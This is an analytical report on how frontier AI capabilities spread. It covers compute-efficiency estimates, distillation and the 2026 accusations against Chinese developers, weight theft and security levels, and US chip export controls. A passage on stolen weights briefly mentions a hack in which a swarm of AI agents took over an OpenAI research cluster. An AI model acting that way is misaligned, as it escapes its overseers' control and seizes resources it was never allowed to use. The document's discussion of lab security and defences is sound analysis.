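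The figure of about 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study looked at 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that developers could match an earlier result with half the compute after about 8.4 months, though the true period could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5 to 14.3 months (the 95% confidence interval). At 8.4 months, the required compute fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times, citing a 2024 study. The figure of about 3 covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later stages such as training a model to reason before it answers.

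*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The paper uses 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, C, the same approach that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that C = k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is how much ability rises with log F, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The average estimate of k is 0.168, based on three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation differ in size but share the same training recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same improvement through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

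The weak point is k, which rests on only twelve models. The second Llama generation gives k = 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and a rate of 20× a year. Overall, the results range from 1× to 50× a year.

The highest estimate comes closest to measuring diffusion. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, estimates how quickly the training compute needed for a capability falls once some model has it. For each 5-point step on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Scher found the models that set a new record for reaching that score with the least training compute, and fitted a line through them. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted by his own judgement of each line's reliability falls by a factor of 57, which he rounds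 to 60.

Some of these lines are noise. One falls by a factor of 30,000 a year, and another, based on two models, by a factor of 2. A critic commenting on Scher's full post argued that wasteful models such as xAI's Grok 3 had set the starting point too high, so that any later model looked efficient. Scher removed the two models in question and still got 16 and 44. The critic withdrew the claim that they drove the result but still objected that dropping so little data could move the average so much. He also pointed out that developers tune newer models to the benchmarks, which exaggerates progress.

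Scher and the critic disagreed less about the future. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025, after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later someone would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute, and the critic predicted about a thirteenth. Both therefore expected the compute required to fall by much more than the older estimate of threefold a year, at least as measured by benchmarks. Scher's 80% interval for the annual reduction ran from twofold to 200-fold.

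The table shows what each rate implies for a developer with R = 16 and a constant budget. The last column adds Epoch AI's figure for cheaper chips.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute needed, per year | Wait | Wait with cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 30 months | 22 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, without known distilled ones | about 6× | 19 months | 15 months |
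| MIRI, median | Cheapest model to reach a given score, 2023–2025 | 16× | 12 months | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | about 60× | 8 months | 7 months |

Anson Ho, first author on the two lower estimates, has since given a higher one in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is about 10 times a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. His 2024 paper assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and he accepts that without this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a lower guess from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that the rate was perhaps 4 times a year.

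Scher asks the right question for diffusion, but his numbers are the noisiest. A rate of around 10 seems a reasonable guess. At that rate, and with cheaper chips, a developer with R = 16 would wait about a year.

### Do catch-up rates already include copying?

Open-weight models have recently been about 3 to 4 months behind on general ability, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts them 6 to 7 months behind on hacking. At a gain of 60 times a year, the wait is close to the hacking lag. Part of that gain comes from copying, however, so the match does not show that efficiency explains the lag.

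Scher deliberately kept distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, in his data. Estimates of training compute normally leave out the compute used to train that other model, so distilled models look very efficient. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, using about 3% of the training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's compute gives a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but nobody could have made DistilBERT without BERT.

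Scher's choice makes sense because he wanted to know how quickly capabilities become cheap in practice. Later developers can learn from earlier models and read published methods, and knowing that a capability is possible saves them from some dead ends. But his rate therefore already includes the effect of copying, so listing copying as a separate cause of diffusion would count it twice.

Ho, Denain and colleagues removed the models they knew to be distilled, so their rate of 6 is closer to measuring efficiency alone. Some distilled models may remain, because developers often don't disclose whether they used another model's outputs. Mertens and colleagues have a similar problem. They estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. They call such differences a company's "secret sauce", but their definition includes the use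 of teacher models, which are the models that distilled models learn from.

There is also evidence that copying explains only part of the progress. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis and got similar results in an appendix that included them. If distillation caused most of the measured progress, leaving those models out should have lowered the rate a lot, unless many of the remaining models were secretly distilled too.

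If the observed lag is four months, then R = g^(1/3). With yearly gains of 6 times from algorithms and 1.49 times from chips, R is about 2, so efficiency alone could explain a four-month lag between companies whose budgets differ by a factor of two. If the follower's budget also grows 3.5 times a year, R rises to about 3. For a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's budget to catch up in four months, g would have to be about 4,000.

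Efficiency gains are therefore enough to explain why a well-funded rival catches up quickly, and in some cases they aren't needed. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview too quickly for costs to have fallen much, so it must have been developing its own model at the same time. When a much poorer developer follows within a few months, copying of some kind probably helped, or its training budget was larger than outsiders thought.

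### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula has so far treated g as the same for everyone, but it may vary because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a made-up example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency for a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP but multiplies it by 1,000 for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

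Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training old and new kinds of model with and without particular innovations. The most important innovation was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. According to Ho's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A laboratory with a thirtieth of the compute therefore got about a quarter of the benefit.

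The team extrapolated these results to the size of frontier training runs. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, algorithms became 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but improvements that depend on scale account for a factor of 2,700. The remaining factor of about 2.6, or 9% a year, would help a developer of any size. A small developer that got only that 9% and the benefit of cheaper chips would take almost six years to close a sixteenfold gap.

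That figure is surely too pessimistic. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure relies on extrapolating by five orders of magnitude to reach frontier scale. They also didn't test better data or later stages of training, where many recent gains seem to come from. And if the leader uses 10²⁶ FLOP, a follower with R = 16 still has more than 10²⁴, far above the range where the transformer's advantage was modest. Scale-dependence is therefore a much bigger obstacle for an individual or a university than for a company like DeepSeek or Moonshot.

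It also makes past rates a less reliable guide to the future. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a 2026 paper, notes that compute and software improved together, so estimates of software progress may include gains that were possible only because compute was rising. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If that growth slowed, measured algorithmic progress might slow too. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that algorithms improve by a factor of only about 1.6 a year when data and model size are held fixed.

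Estimates based on compute leave out the cost of better data. Ho writes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for training agents. If a model needs less compute because its data is better, the money spent on that data offsets some of the saving. A follower avoids that expense only if it can get similar data cheaply, for instance from another model's outputs.

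### The price of running a model

Training costs determine who can build a capability. Most users never build one, so the price that matters to them is the price of running a model. That price has also fallen quickly for any fixed level of ability. *The Price of Progress*, a study by Gundlach and colleagues that Scher cites, found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 next year. Part of the fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. Among open models alone, and after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the price fell by a factor of about 3 each year.

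Other published figures are much higher. Scher found that the price per token for a given score fell by a factor of about 82 a year on his weighting, and OpenAI has claimed a factor of 40 a year for "a given level of intelligence". The price per token is misleading because newer models often use many more tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to run on the same tests, because its tokens were priced about the same and its answers were far longer. Gundlach and colleagues' figure accounts for the number of tokens, so it is the better guide.

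People who always use the newest model may see no fall in cost. A run of the same length cost about as much on Claude Opus 4.6 as on its predecessor, Opus 4.5. If the newer model is useful because it can work for longer, each job costs more. AISI, for example, allowed forty times as many tokens for an attack on a whole network as for a narrow hacking task. It is hard to say how much the typical bill at the frontier has risen, but the price of old capabilities can fall while the price of new ones rises.

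A model that reasons at length can make up for less training by using more computation each time someone runs it. Scher scored such models at their highest reasoning setting but counted only their training compute, so some of the training efficiency he measured comes from shifting computing costs from the developer to the user.

A capability that depends on heavy computation can stay expensive after the model's weights are public, because each attempt still takes hours on costly chips. Scher doubts that this offers much protection, and cites a study in which language models produced working exploits for about $24 each. His critic replied that cost does matter for the hardest tasks models can currently do. A Firefox exploit costs roughly $1,000 with the open-weight GLM-5.3, which partly supports both views. That price would deter a casual attacker but not a criminal gang that expects to earn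 more from one victim.

Cost limits the number of attacks more than it prevents the first one. A gang with $10,000 could afford ten such exploits, while a company or state with a large data centre could run thousands of attempts at once. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to keep this advantage even where performance cannot improve further, because they can run more copies of a model. But the advantage shrinks as models become cheaper to run. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of compute could do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

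## How do ideas, model outputs and stolen weights carry a capability to other developers?

A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's budget would be about a year behind if it relied on efficiency gains alone. Some poorer developers have caught up faster than that, at least on general tests. They may have learned how the leader built its model, trained on that model's outputs, or stolen its weights.

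### Ideas

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Ben Cottier's 2022 study traced what other developers did next. He counted a model as similar to GPT-3 if it had the same basic design and was trained with at least 10²³ FLOP. He examined nine models in detail, including two attempts that seem to have fallen short: PanGu-α, from the Chinese company Huawei, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from the volunteer group EleutherAI.

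DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was the quickest to follow. It had trained a comparable model, Gopher, by about the end of 2020, but the public did not learn of it until December 2021. Meta offered the weights of its version, OPT-175B, to outside researchers in May 2022, almost two years after OpenAI's paper. Cottier thinks the cost of computing was the followers' biggest obstacle, and a shortage of people who could run such large training jobs was the second biggest. The idea itself was a much smaller obstacle because OpenAI had published most of it.

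Laboratories now publish far less about their methods, as with GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, but secrecy does not seem to have slowed followers much. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and several laboratories still had reasoning models within months. DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days after o1, and its weights were free to download. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1's at a speculative 4 × 10²⁵.

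This comparison suggests that a follower can manage without the paper, though it doesn't prove that secrecy is useless, since many more companies had large computers in 2024 than in 2020. Part of the reason is that the product reveals the most important fact, that the approach works. After o1 came out, a laboratory that spent heavily on this kind of training ran a much smaller risk of getting nothing for it. Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information. To keep rivals from learning that an approach works, a developer has to hide the result as well as the method.

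Staff also take ideas with them when they change jobs. A company can sue a former employee who copies confidential files, but it can do little about what the employee remembers. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, doesn't enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. But these moves don't clearly favour the developers that are behind. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral, while others leave universities for the richest laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs.

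Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so even with copying, they evidently still have to find out what works. The leaders also read everyone else's papers. Borrowed ideas probably explain why a lead in methods rarely lasts, but not how a company with far less compute could stay only a few months behind.

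### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants a small model to solve problems such as "A shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" An answer key would give only "$50", but a stronger model also writes out the steps: $40 is 80% of the old price, so the old price is $40 ÷ 0.8. The developer collects the stronger model's solutions to thousands of such problems and trains the small model to predict them word by word. The small model (the "student") then tends to work through new problems the way the stronger model (the "teacher") would.

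In the original form of distillation, the student model also learns the probability the teacher assigned to each possible answer. If the teacher gives a photograph a 70% chance of showing a lynx, 28% a cat and 2% a dog, the student learns that lynxes look a lot like cats, which it couldn't learn from the label "lynx" alone. Closed services generally return finished text without the full probabilities, so a rival learns less from each answer and needs more of them, and the written reasoning becomes especially valuable. Epoch AI considers the word "distillation" inaccurate for training on generated text, but nearly everyone now uses it that way.

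Distillation is ordinary and mostly uncontroversial. Developers distil their own large models to sell smaller, cheaper versions. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs and published them as distilled versions of R1. Their scores show how much capability remains as the student model gets smaller. Size here means the number of weights a model uses for each token. AIME is a hard mathematics competition for school students, MATH is a set of easier competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

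| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. Its GPQA score isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Distillation therefore transfers routine skills to a small model much better than difficult ones. It also transfers factual knowledge poorly, since a small model has less room to store facts. OpenAI's "mini" models come close to their full-sized versions on many tests but often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall.

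Epoch AI, citing Nathan Lambert, says that a developer that imitates a teacher model's reasoning will probably still have to do some reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and learns from its successes and failures. This matters most for long tasks, where a model has to recover from mistakes that its teacher may never have made. In AISI's hacking tests, open-weight models did better on narrow tasks than on a long attack, which fits this pattern, though the tests can't show that distillation caused the difference.

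Safeguards don't reliably carry over either. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the large American developers, warns that others can copy a model's core capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distilled models gained dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. This is plausible because general reasoning helps with both, but Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion and gives only a short summary of the research.

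### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek had consistently tried to distil its frontier models. OpenAI said that most such activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia, according to Caixin Global (2026). Google published a tracker of distillation attacks around the same time. Anthropic has made the most detailed claims, first in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and later in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic counts exchanges, each made up of one request to Claude and the reply.

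| Accused developer | Period | Exchanges claimed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | before 23 February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | before 23 February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | before 23 February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

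The earlier Alibaba figure comes from a letter to senators that Reuters saw, as reported in the text carried by Euronext. The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures shouldn't be added together. The averages are about 640,000 exchanges a day in the first period and 1.6 million in the second. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

The number of exchanges is a rough measure of how much a rival learned. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, while around 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. But not every exchange was necessarily used for training. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of them for training. Those requests contained names, company data and live passwords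 from people who thought they were using a different model.

If that allegation is true, it also makes the lag harder to measure, because a tester who used one of these companies' own services may have been testing Claude part of the time. Tests that run the downloaded weights on another company's machines avoid this problem.

The US government has adopted the accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors in a memo of 23 April. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI, and said that DeepSeek's well-known training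 cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of the data it had extracted. They also wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a hedged claim about Beijing's awareness, not its direction of the campaigns.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February claims when TechInformed covered them, and none of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment. The Chinese embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and in September its spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Neither reply addresses the specific evidence. Anthropic says it traced accounts through internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, details matching the public profiles of senior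 staff, but it hasn't published enough for outsiders to check this.

Most of the people making these arguments have something to gain. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and cites distillation to argue that export controls work better than Chinese progress suggests. Caixin Global says OpenAI and Anthropic strongly championed the government's investigation, so the advisory isn't fully independent confirmation. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. On the other side, Nvidia published a letter in July urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate development methods with unauthorised data collection. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. Nvidia sells chips to many developers, and in August Meta released an open-weight model trained partly by distillation.

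### How much of the catch-up does copying explain?

A podcast episode from the non-profit 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models. According to the episode, the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, which alone should leave Chinese models around 13 months behind, but they are about six and a half months behind. The episode compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips.

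These numbers are consistent with one another. In the formula for the wait, t = ln R / ln g, a fourfold gain reduces R from 16 to 4. Since ln 4 is half of ln 16, the wait halves, from 13 months to six and a half. Epoch AI separately guesses that distillation could save a developer "several-fold" in compute, which is also compatible with a factor of four.

Even so, the factor of four isn't well established. The episode attributes the missing months to distillation, but borrowed ideas and good engineering could account for some of them. The 13-month starting point depends on how quickly compute requirements fall, and some estimates of that rate already include the effect of copying. Epoch AI's evidence is also patchy. In one of its examples, the open model Olmo 3 beat comparable models while using a sixth as many training tokens, but its developers had also changed several other things.

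In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan argued that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. He pointed to published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. His argument is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of the advisory, that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. A company can rely heavily on distillation and still need its own methods, compute and reinforcement learning to build a good model. On present evidence, copying outputs probably saves a developer with little compute several months at each step, but seems unlikely to replace the rest of the work.

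Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, from the public, and says it has seen no distillation attempts against either. If outputs are an important route, the abilities that only these models have should spread more slowly than usual. So far they seem to have spread more slowly, since open-weight models have probably still not matched Mythos Preview. But the jump in ability was also unusually large, which alone could explain the delay.

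The test became harder to interpret in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model built on Mythos with extra safeguards. The advisory alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of Fable 5's output. Kimi K3 came out only 37 days after Fable 5, so those outputs could have affected only the last part of its training. Later models could use them much more fully.

### Countermeasures and what they cost honest users

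Providers look for accounts that send unusually large numbers of similar requests aimed at a narrow set of skills. They close fake accounts, check new customers' identities and warn other companies about suspicious networks. They make each answer less useful to someone copying the model, mainly by hiding or summarising the model's reasoning. They can also withhold a model from the public.

Most of the evidence on whether these measures work comes from Anthropic, and it is mixed. The company says it rejected the vast majority of one laboratory's twelve thousand test attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, but some succeeded, and the laboratory used those methods in a larger campaign. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another. MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.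 The volumes Anthropic reported in summer were far larger than those it reported in February, so the measures have evidently not stopped large-scale copying. They may have made it slower or more expensive, but it is impossible to tell by how much from the published numbers.

A late ban also can't undo the copying. CNAS (2026), a report from an American security think tank, argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil. The saved answers and the model trained on them remain useful after the account is banned.

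Some of this protection makes things harder for honest customers. Anthropic has tightened checks on students, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters used the programmes meant for these groups. Customers who see only a summary of a model's reasoning have more trouble finding out why the model made a mistake. Detectors also flag honest customers by mistake. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest accounts. It would flag 95 distillers and 999 honest customers, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but any detector has this problem when the behaviour it looks for is rare.

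The harm from such errors depends partly on whether the customer knows about them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it had an older model, Opus 4.8, handle requests that triggered certain safeguards. It notified users if the trigger was hacking, biology or chemistry, but not if it was suspected distillation. AI researchers objected that the company was misleading its users and hampering open research, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Anthropic apologised and made the distillation safeguard visible on 11 June.

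Anthropic had some reason to hide it. When a safeguard is visible, a distiller can see that a request has failed and try something else. When it is hidden, the distiller may waste weeks training on worse answers. However, a researcher who unknowingly gets the older model may publish wrong results about the newer one, and nobody can appeal against a decision they don't know about. In September the three US agencies nevertheless advised providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without notice, while informing legitimate researchers. This would work if providers could reliably tell the two groups apart, but then they could ban the distillers instead. Visible restrictions seem better for ordinary customers, even though they protect less well against distillation.

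### Stolen weights

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* notes that the copiers in the Alibaba case obtained Claude's answers, not its weights, code or training data. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model, including abilities that its developer has never offered to the public. Stealing an account's access key is much less serious. Anthropic describes criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks, but the provider could still monitor their activity and cancel the key.

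In 2024 the American research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer's defences should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled professionals looking for easy targets | One expert, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
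| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | About ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Training a frontier model now costs far more than $10 million, so even a level 4 operation to steal one could be much cheaper than building a comparable model, which gives a state that badly wants one a reason to try. RAND judged that level 5 would take years to reach and probably require government help, because few companies know how the most capable states attack.

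Many defences against weight theft are simple in principle. A developer can keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people read them, and confine them to machines that run only approved software. It can also limit how fast data leaves those machines. A file the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, about 1.4 terabytes, would take more than 16 days to leave through a connection limited to one megabyte a second, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit can still let the model's answers through, because they are tiny compared with its weights. But such limits also slow down researchers who need to move models between computers, which is a serious drawback for a company racing its competitors.

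In May 2025, Anthropic put into effect a published security standard, called ASL-3, meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. It does not cover the most sophisticated state attackers, so it corresponds roughly to RAND's third level. Anthropic decided for itself that it met the standard. There is little public evidence about laboratories' security in 2026, partly because a detailed description would help attackers.

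Some outsiders are much more pessimistic. After the November elections, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said it was "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was already stealing weights from American companies. He gave no evidence of a particular theft, so this is a judgement about how weak the defences are. He also called for a full account of a hack in which a swarm of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster. That incident suggests laboratories now have to treat their own AI agents as possible insider threats, although it doesn't show that any weights got out.

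The best-documented cases are of other kinds:

- In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.
- In 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.
- A hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took details of its technology, but reportedly didn't reach the systems that held its models.
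- In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing confidential documents about the company's AI chips and supercomputers.

In the first two cases, weights leaked through people who had permission to use them. The hacker and Ding took information about how to build AI, so their cases are examples of ideas spreading. None of the four is a confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights by an outside attacker. Punto Informatico also mentions a White House suspicion that China had gained access to Mythos, but that could mean using the model through an account without having its weights.

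The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. The victim still has its own copy, so nothing goes missing, and a state agency that stole a model could use it privately for years. The record does show that trusted recipients are a weakness. Cloud companies host some closed models for their developers, so the security of those weights also depends on the hosts.

### Comparing the routes

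| Route | Is it lawful? | What traces does it leave? | Can one company slow it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Yes for published research, hiring and imitation; no for taking confidential files | Few, unless someone copies files | Only for its own unpublished methods |
| Outputs | Yes with permission; without it, usually a breach of contract, and often fraud in how copiers get access | Many, in the provider's records of requests | Partly, for its own models |
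| Stolen weights | No | Perhaps some, though a skilled thief may leave none that the victim finds | Largely, together with its hosts |

The law is least clear for outputs. Osmonbekov (2026) writes that American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough for a company to use in court, and that American companies had therefore chosen to lobby rather than sue. The use of fake identities and stolen payment cards is easier to prosecute, but a court in one country can do little about a company in another.

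A company also has limited power over distillation because copiers can switch to another company's model. The advisory alleges that DeepSeek targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. Even if Anthropic made Claude impossible to distil, a rival could gain similar skills from one of the others, so the success of distillation depends largely on the least protected frontier model. This is the main argument for companies to act together. Weight security has the same problem once several companies have the capability, because a thief can get it from any one of them that is careless.

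A laboratory that is alone at the frontier has more control. It can withhold its model, which cuts off access to the outputs almost completely, and spend heavily on protecting the weights. Rivals will still know that the capability exists, and withholding the model makes it more attractive to steal because they can't get its outputs any other way.

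## What do export controls on chips and models achieve?

Export controls let governments limit, to some extent, which chips AI companies can buy and whom they can serve. A company can protect its own models but can't impose such limits on its rivals. The controls prohibit sending a listed item abroad, or giving it to a foreign person, without a licence. The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and it also controlled two AI models for 18 days in June 2026. China proposed its own controls on models in October 2026.

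### How a chip control works

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, and large runs typically get about 40% of that. The run would need about 32,000 chips for three months. A country with a million such chips could carry out 31 of these runs at once if it used the chips for nothing else. A country with a sixteenth as many could carry out one, and would be slightly short of the chips for a second.

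Developers also need chips for experiments and for answering customers' requests. A company that puts nearly all its chips into one training run tests fewer ideas, serves fewer people and earns less to fund the next model. Chip controls should therefore reduce how many large models a rival can train and how many users it can serve. They are much less likely to prevent a single large run, and one run is enough to spread a capability if the developer publishes the weights.

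Chip controls mostly don't stop AI capabilities from spreading through published research and downloadable models. Learning a method from a paper doesn't require advanced chips, and about a dozen of Nvidia's H200 chips have enough memory to run Kimi K3.1 Pro. A criminal gang could rent that many almost anywhere. The controls are more of an obstacle for a state agency that wants to run thousands of copies of a model at once.

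### American chip rules since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, introduced the first controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them on 7 October 2022. It extended them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One aim was to stop Nvidia and others from selling chips they had designed to fall just below the original limits, as the Romanian news site Ziare.com recounts in *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*. In December 2024 the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips depend on.

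The Biden administration went much further in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extended chip licensing worldwide and also covered the weights of certain advanced closed models. Nvidia objected that the rule would control hardware already common in gaming computers, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, and a trade group feared it would discourage foreigners from using American technology. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency. A few days earlier, the Trump administration announced it wouldn't enforce the rule.

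In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened the controls so that Chinese companies could apply to buy the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), a seller may ship at most half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States, and the buyer must keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. According to House committee figures cited by Ziare.com, the administration authorised the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Many may never have arrived, because Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying H200s to protect its own chipmakers.

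Chinese companies could also rent chips that they couldn't buy. 80,000 Hours mentions Tencent's deal with the American company Oracle and a cluster that ByteDance runs in Norway, though most of the rented computing power is in Southeast Asia. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and carry it home.

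A rule that the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 chips of a more advanced type. The two figures are consistent if those chips are a little over twice as fast as H100s.

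At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training in about five months. They would need more than two years to train the largest Chinese models, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The limit therefore still allows the training of a fairly strong model, but makes it hard to keep up with the frontier on rented chips. A company could rent from several unconnected data centres, since the rule combines chips across data centres only if they are linked, but splitting one training run between distant sites is slow and difficult.

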